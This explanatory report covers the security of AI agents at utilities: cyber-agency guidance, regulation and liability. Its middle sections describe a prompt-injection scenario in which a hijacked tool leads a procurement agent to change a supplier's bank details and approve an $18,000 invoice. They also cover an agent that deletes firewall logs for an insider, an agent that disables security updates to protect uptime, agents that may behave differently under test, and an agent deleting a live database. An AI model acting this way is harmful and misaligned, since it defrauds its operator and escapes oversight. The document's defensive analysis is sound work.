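Attackers' current tools may be easier to detect. Help Net Security reports that they favour speed over stealth, so they tend to produce bursts of activity and are likely to touch decoys. A decoy is a fake server or account that no employee has a reason to use, so almost any contact with it is suspicious. Decoys therefore produce far fewer false alarms than a detector that monitors a million ordinary events. The water company could reasonably let an agent isolate a laptop that tries to log in to a decoy at 3 a.m.

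The Australian Signals Directorate also advises organisations to test a defensive tool on their own network, with noisy and incomplete data, and to practise working without it. The water company could run an agent for a month with its containment powers turned off and have an analyst review each action it would have taken. The trial would show whether the agent would have locked out the control-room supplier, and would give the company a measured value of *p* to use instead of a benchmark figure.

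Small utilities may have nobody to do this work. In SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*, John Watters, who runs the security company iCounter, describes a water utility where one IT person covers everything from email to the controllers in the treatment plant. Such a utility has the most to gain from automatic containment, because nobody is on duty when that person is asleep, but it is also the least able to test an agent or undo its mistakes. Roth recommends removing whatever attackers can reach and staff don't need, such as old accounts, unused remote connections and forgotten web services. A utility can do that during working hours, and then neither staff nor an agent has to decide at night whether to cut off those connections.

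## The allied cyber agencies' guidance of 2025 and 2026

The cyber security agencies of allied governments have published two free guidance documents that a utility can use even if it can't test its own AI agents. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is mainly about AI connected to operational technology (OT). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is about LLM agents in ordinary IT systems, so it applies more directly to a business network.

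| | *Principles* (December 2025) | *Careful adoption* (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies | Nine: CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI from the US, and one each from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK | Six: CISA and the NSA from the US, and one each from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK |
| Intended readers | Owners and operators of critical infrastructure | Government, critical infrastructure and industry organisations that develop, sell or run agents |
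| Legal force | None; operators follow it voluntarily | None; the advice is general, and the agencies accept no liability for losses |

Voluntary advice can influence decisions inside a company, even though binding rules come from regulators, such as the one in New York that ordered utilities to report their use of AI. In *AI creates new security risks for OT networks, warns NSA*, Dunn (2025) quotes Sam Maesschalck, an OT engineer at the training company Immersive Labs, who expects engineers to cite the December principles when they "push back on unsafe or rushed adoption".

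### Four principles for AI in OT

The December document has four principles: understand AI, consider its use in operational technology, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. These would apply if the water company wanted a model that warns when a pump's bearing is about to fail.

To understand the model, staff would learn how it can go wrong. For example, its accuracy might fall after the company changes how it runs the pumps. Technicians would also keep practising their own checks, because the agencies warn that reliance on AI erodes manual skills.

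The company would then consider whether it needs AI, since replacing bearings on a fixed schedule might work well enough. If it still wants the model, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise it to negotiate a contract in which the vendor explains the AI features in detail. The company should also control when those features are on and set rules for how the vendor uses company data.

Senior managers, engineers and security staff would handle governance by agreeing on who is responsible for what and testing the model away from live equipment first. For oversight, the company would log the model's decisions under the model's own identity and plan how to work without it. The agencies stress that people remain responsible for physical safety.

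The agencies' firmest warning is that operators "almost certainly" should not let language models make safety decisions in OT. They cite the risk of fabricated answers and doubt that AI is reliable enough to make critical decisions independently.

The warning applies less clearly to office work that affects safety. The water company's agent writes work orders in the business network, but a crew's safety may depend on closing the valves listed in an order. If the agent dispatches the order without the planner checking each valve against the drawings, a language model rather than a person has in effect made the safety decision. The company should therefore treat the isolation steps as a safety decision even though the agent never connects to OT.

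### Sending data out instead of letting AI in

CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer a push-based design, in which the OT network sends out the data an AI system needs and the system has no standing access to OT. If a company instead gave a maintenance model an account on the OT network so that it could query the historian for plant readings at any time, anyone who took over the model's software would have a way into OT.

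At the water company, a program inside the OT network could calculate each pump's average vibration every hour and send the result to the buffer zone. The company would record the transfer there, then pass the data through a one-way link to the business network. If a malicious email misdirected an agent that used this data, the agent couldn't send a command back along the same route. Sending averages also gives a thief less to steal than sending every reading, although an hourly average may hide a short spike that a technician would want to see.

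One-way transfer protects the equipment better than it protects the data. The agencies warn that a central store of plant data could help an attacker plan a more targeted attack, and that a model trained on short-lived readings may preserve them. An assistant with a flaw like EchoLeak could still leak any data that had reached the business network.

In Rowe's *Principles for AI use in OT*, Rob Demain, who runs the security company e2e-assure, approved of giving AI a read-only feed but said the agencies could "go harder and discourage AI use on anything connected to OT". Such a rule would be easier to enforce than a list of precautions. But many business networks connect to OT through a buffer zone, so a company would have to decide whether the rule also covered an agent that reads only copied data. A strict version could also rule out simple machine-learning models, which engineers have used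 in critical infrastructure for many years.

### When to return to a non-AI system

The agencies advise operators to set thresholds for falling back to non-AI systems, but leave each operator to choose what to measure and how bad the result must be to trigger the fallback.

The document's only figures come from an example in which a fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company hopes to reduce downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The example includes no limit at which the company would stop using the AI. The only risk it lists is replacing equipment too early, although a failure the AI missed could do much more damage.

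The agencies note that timing requirements and safety procedures differ between sectors, so a limit that is safe for a water pump might be dangerous for a power station. That is a good reason not to set one limit for every sector, but an example of a fallback threshold would have helped, because choosing one is difficult.

Suppose the water company has four bearing failures a year and decides to return to scheduled replacement if the model misses more than 10% of them. A single miss would exceed that limit, because it is 25% of the year's failures. A year without a miss is also weak evidence that the model meets the limit, since a model that misses 30% of failures still has a 24% chance of catching all four (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). The company therefore needs evidence that arrives sooner, such as gaps in the sensor data or a technician's vibration measurements that contradict the forecast.

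In SecureWorld's *NSA, CISA Guidance Demands a Secure-by-Design Approach for AI in OT*, Marcus Fowler of Darktrace Federal praises what he sees as a shift from static thresholds to monitoring a system's behaviour. Darktrace sells such monitoring and contributed to the guidance. The agencies are more cautious, describing this as a change operators can make as their processes mature. Static thresholds remain useful because a monitoring system that keeps learning may come to treat a slow decline as normal.

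### Five groups of risk from agents

In the May document, ASD's ACSC and its partners sort the risks of LLM agents into five groups.

| Group | What goes wrong | Example based on the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has too much access, or someone steals its identity | An email assistant can write to every inbox |
| Design and configuration | The way the company set up the system leaves a gap | A support agent relies on old permission checks after an attacker takes over its scheduling tool |
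| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a harmful way | An agent with the goal of maximising uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structure | Errors or attacks spread between connected agents and tools | One agent makes up an answer and others treat it as fact |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an action or who is responsible | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and each log shows only part of the process |

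The groups help a company look for problems, but they overlap, and a group's name can suggest the wrong remedy. Under behaviour, the agencies describe an insider who asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, even though the insider isn't a member of the privileged IT group. Removing the agent's permission to delete logs would be much more reliable than rewriting its instructions, which is the remedy the name "behaviour" might suggest.

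The NSA (2026) warns that over-privileged agents "can amplify the impact of a single compromise", and the agencies' procurement scenario shows how.

### How the procurement agent becomes a confused deputy

In this fictional scenario, an organisation puts a procurement agent in charge of purchase approvals and messages to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. It reviews these permissions only when it installs the agent. Other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's output without checking it.

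An attacker then takes over a low-risk tool that the agent uses. At the water company, this could be a service that looks up delivery dates. The agencies note elsewhere in the guidance that a tool can send instructions to the model, and the attack would probably work this way. Instead of a date, the service might return instructions to replace a supplier's bank details and approve an $18,000 invoice.

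The attacker has no permission to do either, but the agent does. The finance system checks the agent's account, finds the necessary permission and sends the money. This makes the agent a confused deputy. The log shows the procurement agent approving an invoice, as it does every day, so nobody notices.

The agencies don't go through the scenario failure by failure, but their recommendations cover each one.

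| Failure | Recommended control | How the water company could apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Broad access | Minimum permissions, and separate agents for separate functions | The agent that writes to suppliers can't change contracts or bank details |
| A single review of permissions | A central check of every request | A policy engine checks each payment against current rules |
| Trust between agents | Strict limits on handoffs, and confirmation from several sources | The payment agent compares the invoice with the contract and the delivery record |
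| A compromised tool | An approved list of tools, and validation of their responses | Ordinary code accepts only a date from the delivery service |
| Payments the attacker couldn't make directly | Human approval for high-impact actions | A clerk confirms new bank details with the supplier |
| Logs that look normal | Independent monitoring that compares agents' reports with system logs | Software raises an alert when bank details change just before a payment |

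Some of these controls are much stronger than others because they work even if nobody notices the attack. The attacker's instruction never reaches the model if the delivery service can return only a date, and an agent that can't change bank details will still send the money to the real supplier.

The central check is weaker if its rules cover only which actions the agent may take, because the agent is allowed to approve invoices. The agencies also recommend short-lived credentials. These stop a thief from using stolen credentials after they expire, but they don't stop an attacker who works through the agent while its credentials are valid.

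A clerk who approves a payment needs to see what is unusual about it. A request to pay a regular supplier $18,000 would look routine, so the screen should show that the bank account is new. The clerk should then call the supplier at the number in the company's older records, since an attacker who changed the account may also have changed the phone number on the invoice.

The agencies also suggest having redundant agents check each other's outputs. This would add little if both agents read the same altered bank details.

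### What counts as a low-risk task

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Yet they begin the same document by noting that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence, where they "support mission-critical capabilities". The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), a web edition last modified in September, has nearly the same opening.

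The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since one describes what organisations do and the other what they should do. An agent might also do only minor jobs for a critical service. But the agencies evidently expect some organisations to use agents for riskier work. For example, they recommend that high-stakes actions require both agreement among several agents and a person's approval.

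The British agency explained its caution in a blog post that New Business reprinted. Agents can have wider access than other AI tools, interpret goals in unexpected ways and act faster than people can review, and their actions are hard to explain. The agency warns that an agent is "not ready for deployment" if an organisation can't understand, monitor or contain what it does. A practical reading is that the company must know what the agent can access, see what it has done and be able to stop it. Few agents would pass if the test were taken literally, because the most advanced AI systems are, as the agency acknowledges, notoriously difficult to interpret.

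The agencies don't define "low-risk", and the closest they come is recommending that organisations classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. At the water company, an agent that sorts invoices into folders would probably qualify as low-risk, because staff can move a misplaced invoice. An agent that dispatches crews probably wouldn't, because a mistake could leave a pump off for hours, which staff couldn't undo.

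Document search is harder to classify. An agent that finds network diagrams for engineers changes nothing, so its mistakes may be easy to correct, but the diagrams are sensitive. A strict reading of the advice would exclude this agent and many others that a utility would find useful. Risk also depends on which actions an agent can combine, since one that can read diagrams and email suppliers could leak a diagram.

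According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wants more research into how to show conclusively that defensive actions thought to be low-risk really are low-risk.

The Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), from the same five countries as the May guidance, have also pressed for more use of AI. On 22 June 2026, they wrote that attackers already use AI and "Defenders must do the same".

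By August, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions, the British agency was also advising on riskier uses. According to Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the agency said organisations should start by working out how much autonomy an agent needs. For higher-risk deployments, they should run the agent in a robust sandbox and block network connections by default where possible. They should not rely only on a model's built-in safeguards, and they should be able to halt the agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its connection to the model.

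For a company that already has an agent in an important role, this is more useful than advice not to have one. It is temporary, since the agency is still developing formal guidance to replace it.

### Expanding an agent's role without reliable tests

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend giving agents little access and autonomy at first and using continuous evaluation to decide when to allow more. But they warn that standards for agents are immature and that gaps in current evaluation methods can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". A small change in wording may alter a test's result, and some agents may behave differently when they are being tested.

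The December document describes a similar gap for OT, since most international AI standards were written for IT systems. The British agency recommends a European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, as a baseline, but that standard covers AI systems in general rather than agents in particular.

A company could rely on the agent's record at work instead, but that takes longer than managers may expect. Suppose the water company's agent writes 300 work orders without a serious mistake. If its true error rate were 1%, it would have about a 5% chance of such a record (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the company could be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 such orders. At 20 orders a week, that would take nearly three years, and the company would have to start again if it changed the model or system prompt. The calculation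 also assumes that future jobs resemble past ones and that nobody is attacking the agent.

The agencies recommend assuming that agents may behave unexpectedly and putting resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. This is sensible, because the company can limit the damage from a mistake without knowing how often the agent makes one. The planner might let the agent order parts worth up to $200 after a few hundred good orders, since any mistake would cost little, but the same record would be much too short to justify letting it shut off pumps.

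### Who does the work

Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* counts more than 100 recommendations in the May document and suggests weighing them against other business priorities. An appendix lists the security measures an organisation should have in place before introducing agents, such as strong authentication and a tested incident plan. The agencies don't otherwise rank their recommendations, so a small utility has to decide which ones to adopt first.

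Practitioners' documented objections are mostly about this burden. Maesschalck told Dunn that AI in OT will fail if operators don't first fix older problems, such as missing equipment inventories and devices that can't supply enough data. Dunn adds that the December document doesn't address the lack of money for OT security.

Harshil Parikh of the software security company Checkmarx supports the British agency's August advice but calls monitoring agents as closely as human users "the part nobody budgets for". In Professional Security Magazine's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, Parikh compares an agent to a new user who works nights and weekends and never asks permission. He says someone has to be able to stop it at once, "without a meeting". Such monitoring does cost money, though Checkmarx builds agents with these controls and so benefits if customers take the advice seriously.

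In its blog post, the British agency asks organisations to decide in advance who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. The people responsible also need the authority and the incentive to intervene. At a utility with one IT person, that person may fill all five roles. They would approve the agent's access and later review any incident that the access caused, so the utility might need a manager or an outside firm to do the review.

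The agencies also suggest asking whether a task needs an agent. The water company uses one partly because technicians send badly spelt emails that leave out the pump's number. A web form with a list of pumps would solve that problem and would not need monitoring at night.

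## New York's order that utilities report their use of AI

Utilities must obey orders from the regulator that sets their prices, while the allied agencies' advice is voluntary. On 17 September 2026, the New York State Public Service Commission, which regulates electric, gas and water companies, voted to require the state's utilities to report twice a year on their use of AI. The first reports were due within 60 days, by mid-November, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*.

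The commission's chair, Rory Christian, acknowledged that some investor-owned utilities already use AI and that New Yorkers may benefit, but said the potential upside "does not come without risk". Dennis DiBari of the Department of Public Service, which provides the commission's staff, described the possible failure or misconfiguration of AI in critical infrastructure as "a new risk category". WXXI News also mentions concerns about privacy, fabricated information and attacks on infrastructure by AI that nobody can control. It reports no example of AI causing trouble at a New York utility, so the order seems meant to find out how much risk there is.

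National Grid, one of the state's large utilities, said it was reviewing the inquiry and would "provide the inventory requested". It also said it has policies and controls to protect customer data and comply with the law. It did not say whether it uses agents or, if so, what they can change.

Under the order, utilities describe their own AI systems. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) calls this an audit, which suggests that someone outside the company checks its records. None of the first reports appears to be public yet, so there is no public evidence of what the utilities told the commission about agents, human oversight or vendors.

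### What a list of AI systems can show

Suppose the water company is an investor-owned utility in New York and has to list its maintenance agent. WXXI News reports that the review will cover how utilities use AI and which types they use, such as machine learning or generative AI. The first row below corresponds to this information, and the other rows are details that a regulator could also request.

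| Entry | What the commission could do with it | What it still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI, used for maintenance | Count the utilities that use such tools | Whether the tool summarises reports or dispatches crews |
| Can create and dispatch work orders | Pick out the agents that can act without approval | Whether the agent's account has wider access than the company thinks |
| A planner approves each order | Compare the arrangement with other companies' | Whether the planner reads the orders |
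| Names of the vendor and model | Find every utility that one flaw would affect | Whether the vendor has changed the model since |
| No incidents | Ask how the company looks for them | Whether anyone would have noticed one |

The vendor's name may be the most useful entry, because no utility can see how many others depend on the same vendor. The CrowdStrike update crashed computers at many organisations at once because they all relied on one vendor.

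A company can only report what it knows. The engineer in the Kiro outage had more access than Amazon expected, so even an inventory Amazon wrote in good faith the day before would probably have understated what the agent could do. Employees may also paste company documents into a chatbot without telling anyone. Reports filed six months apart could also miss a flaw like EchoLeak if it appeared and was fixed between them.

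An inventory also doesn't test AI systems or limit what they can do. The commission could learn that an agent dispatches crews on its own and still have no rule against it. The commission plans to use the reports to decide what further regulation it needs, so for now the order may influence utilities mainly by making someone in each company compile the list.

New York officials call the order one of the first efforts of its kind in the country. Arizona's regulator began asking similar questions six months earlier, but did not require companies to answer. The Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry* (2026) requests information from electric, gas and larger water companies about their use of AI in operations, including planning, storm response and equipment procurement. It emphasises efficiency and announces a workshop to be held before the end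 of the year. A voluntary inquiry may attract franker discussion, but the companies with the weakest practices can decline to take part.

### Connecticut's petition

On 13 October 2026, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, who represents utility customers, asked the state's Public Utilities Regulatory Authority (PURA) to open a similar review. Keller (2026) reports that the petition cites statements that Avangrid and Eversource, which own utilities in the state, made about adopting AI tools.

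The questions proposed in Connecticut are better suited to finding risky agents than a list of uses and types of AI. According to Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe*, utilities would report each system's objectives, the level of human oversight and the policies that govern it. The review would cover areas including customer systems, procurement, storm response and outside vendors. It would also examine data breaches whether or not they involved AI, so PURA could compare AI incidents with others.

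The petitioners make a better case for asking utilities about AI than for claiming it has caused harm. They point to California wildfires that grew ten times bigger than a utility's AI forecast, but without a conventional forecast of the same fires for comparison, this doesn't show that AI made the utility's response worse. They also mention a winter storm that conventional weather models predicted better than AI models, but concede that they don't know whether any utility in the region relied on AI to forecast it. Both examples concern forecasting rather than agents. The case for asking is stronger because it is unclear how much Connecticut's utilities use AI, and only the companies can say.

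PURA does not appear to have announced a decision on the petition. In February 2025, four state senators had already asked it for a plan to strengthen cyber security, due by the end of that year, according to the Connecticut Senate Democrats.

If PURA orders reports, the public may not see much of them. Connecticut law exempts records that could endanger utility infrastructure or compromise an IT system. Hartford Business Journal's *Eversource's bid to seal 300,000 rate case pages draws pushback* describes a separate dispute in which an Eversource lawyer argued that the company can withhold all of an exempt document instead of blacking out the sensitive parts. Coleman's office opposes sealing the pages on grounds of cost.

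Some secrecy is justified because a list of agents, their permissions and their vendors would help an attacker choose a target. But PURA could publish how many agents can act without approval, and in which kinds of work, without naming the systems.

### New York's binding security rules

The same New York commission has adopted general information technology rules that will constrain agents much more than the reporting order does. According to *New York's New Water Systems and Public Utilities Cybersecurity Regulations* (Copeland, Spencer and Ryan, 2026), utilities must limit users' access privileges, monitor their networks continuously and keep audit trails for at least three years. They must also have an outside firm audit them every year, and the department's staff can audit them on request.

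The limits on access would apply to an agent's account too. An auditor could also check things an inventory can't show, such as whether the account's actual permissions match those the water company reported. The audit trail will be much less useful if the agent works under an employee's login.

These rules cover accidents less clearly than attacks. Utilities must notify the department of certain cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours. Those would very likely include a planted email that led an agent to leak network diagrams, but probably not an agent's own mistake, such as sending a crew to the wrong pump. The commission might learn of such a mistake only if utilities include mistakes in their AI reports.

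The rules take effect on 1 June 2027 and give companies 180 days to comply, so utilities will have filed at least two AI reports before the full requirements apply. The rules also leave gaps. *The New York Public Service Commission Takes Steps*, the law firm Hodgson Russ's account of the 2025 draft, notes that the commission chose to address IT first and OT later. The draft exempted municipal corporations and most companies with fewer than 50,000 customers.

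A town's water department may therefore fall outside the commission's rules, but the state health department has its own rules for community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people. Copeland and colleagues write that these systems must report incidents within 24 hours and vulnerabilities within 48 hours of identifying them. Systems serving more than 50,000 people must also log network activity and put a qualified person in charge of security. A small utility with one IT person has the fewest obligations, though it most needs help with an agent.

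### Grid standards that follow the information

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory security standards for the high-voltage grid, called Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP). In the United States, penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day. The standards centre on the systems that control the grid, so most of them don't apply to an agent that handles billing or purchasing. They don't cover water companies.

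NERC's standards apply to the business network in two ways. First, they protect information that someone could use to gain unauthorised access to important grid control systems or threaten their security, which can include a detailed network diagram. CIP-011 requires a company to identify such information and protect it wherever it is stored or used. CIP-004 requires the company to authorise each person's access, review it at least every 15 months and withdraw it when someone leaves.

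If a power company connects a document-search agent to a folder of these diagrams, the search index will contain protected information, and the vendor's servers and the agent's saved conversations may too. The company has to protect all of these copies. The rule on authorisation is harder to apply, because it concerns individuals and an agent may read on behalf of many people. A cautious company would have the agent check, for every question, whether the person asking is authorised to see the document, much as Microsoft's compound identity does.

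An agent can also fall under the standards as security software. Many of the standards cover systems anywhere in the company that control or monitor electronic access to the grid's control systems. They would not cover a defensive agent that reads only office email, but they would probably cover one that can change the firewall between the office and the control centre. The company would then have to test and document changes to the agent, which is awkward when the vendor updates the model every few months.

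### Whether an office agent is a "safety component"

The European Union's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI intended as a safety component in managing or operating critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 3 defines a safety component as a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property.

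Document search, billing and customer service almost certainly fall outside this category. The water company's work-order agent is harder to classify. If it names the wrong isolation valve, it can endanger the crew, which seems to meet the second half of the definition. But the Act's introductory text describes safety components of critical infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity or the safety of people and property. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm controls in data centres. A program that writes maintenance orders does not closely resemble either, especially if a planner checks the valves.

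An ordinary work-order agent probably isn't a safety component, but one that decides the isolation steps could be. This depends largely on the system's intended purpose. A company that gives a general assistant a high-risk purpose can become the provider under the Act, with the duties that normally fall on the maker, such as risk management, technical documentation and testing. The water company could take on those duties by changing a system prompt, without realising it.

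The introductory text also excludes components used solely for cyber security. A defensive agent that could cut off the control room's supplier during a repair would therefore fall outside the category, even though its mistakes might affect the pumps more directly than a bad work order would. A scheduling agent might still be high-risk, because the Act also lists AI that allocates work according to employees' behaviour or personal traits. An agent that picks the technicians with the fastest past repairs might qualify, but one that picks a crew because it is free on Thursday wouldn't.

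These high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, and lawmakers took up the proposal in 2026. An operator planning a deployment should check the amended text before relying on either date.

### NIS2 and the whole business network

The EU's NIS2 directive is likely to matter more for most office agents, because it applies whether or not a system uses AI or performs a safety function. It applies to most medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and drinking water, and covers the networks and information systems they use in their operations or to provide their services, such as a utility's purchasing and maintenance systems.

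Companies must manage the risks to these systems with measures that include access control, backups, incident handling and checks on suppliers. Senior managers must approve the measures and can be held liable if the company breaches them. For essential entities, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Unlike a rule limited to attacks, NIS2 also covers accidents. It defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, whether or not anyone intended it. If an agent deleted the live work-order system, as Cursor deleted PocketOS's database, that would be an incident. If the deletion caused or could cause severe disruption or financial loss, the company would have to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

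NIS2, however, is a directive, so it takes effect through national laws. Many countries missed the October 2024 deadline for adopting them, so a company that operates in several countries can face different procedures. NIS2 also sets no limits specific to agents, so a company has to work out for itself that "access control" should mean a separate account for the agent and no permission to delete backups.

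### Who answers for an agent's mistake

Suppose the water company's agent names the wrong valve, the planner approves the order and the crew floods a street of basements. The residents will normally seek compensation from the water company first. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misled about fares. The sum was under C$1,000 and the decision doesn't bind other courts, but a utility would find it difficult to avoid the same reasoning, because an agent has no money or legal personality and someone else has to answer for it.

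The company also answers to its regulator. Hodgson Russ explains that New York's commission bases its security rules on utilities' long-standing duty to provide safe and adequate service at just and reasonable rates. The utility has this duty no matter who wrote the software. If a commission finds that the company was careless, it can also refuse to let the company recover the cost of the flood through customers' bills, leaving shareholders to pay.

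The company may then try to recover the money from the vendor, and the result will depend heavily on the contract. Software suppliers often cap their liability, sometimes at roughly what the customer paid in a year, which could be far less than the cost of a flooded street. Fault can also be hard to divide, as it was between Crane and Railway after the PocketOS deletion. A fair division would hold each party responsible for what it controlled. Customers apparently couldn't have prevented EchoLeak, so Microsoft was responsible for that flaw, but a utility that gives an agent a senior manager's account is responsible for that choice.

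The model's developer is usually the hardest to hold responsible. If the vendor buys access to the model and resells it inside a product, the utility may have no contract with the developer. The developer can also argue that it supplied a general model and did not know anyone would use it to choose valves.

A new EU product liability directive changes this for some victims. It treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for injury or damage to their homes without proving that the maker was negligent, but they must still prove that the product was defective and caused the harm. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, which might include a model developer. But the directive protects individuals, so the water company couldn't use it to recover its own losses.

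The outcome of all these disputes will depend on records of the text the agent received, the model version that was running, the account's permissions and who approved the order. The utility's contract with the vendor should give it access to the vendor's part of those records and notice of model changes, because the utility will have little bargaining power after a flood.

The log will also contain the planner's name, which makes the planner easy to blame. But the approval is poor evidence of carelessness if the company gave the planner 200 orders a day and a screen that showed only an "approve" button. The managers who set the workload and the agent's permissions had more power to prevent the mistake. A regulator can ask for those managers' names before anything goes wrong.
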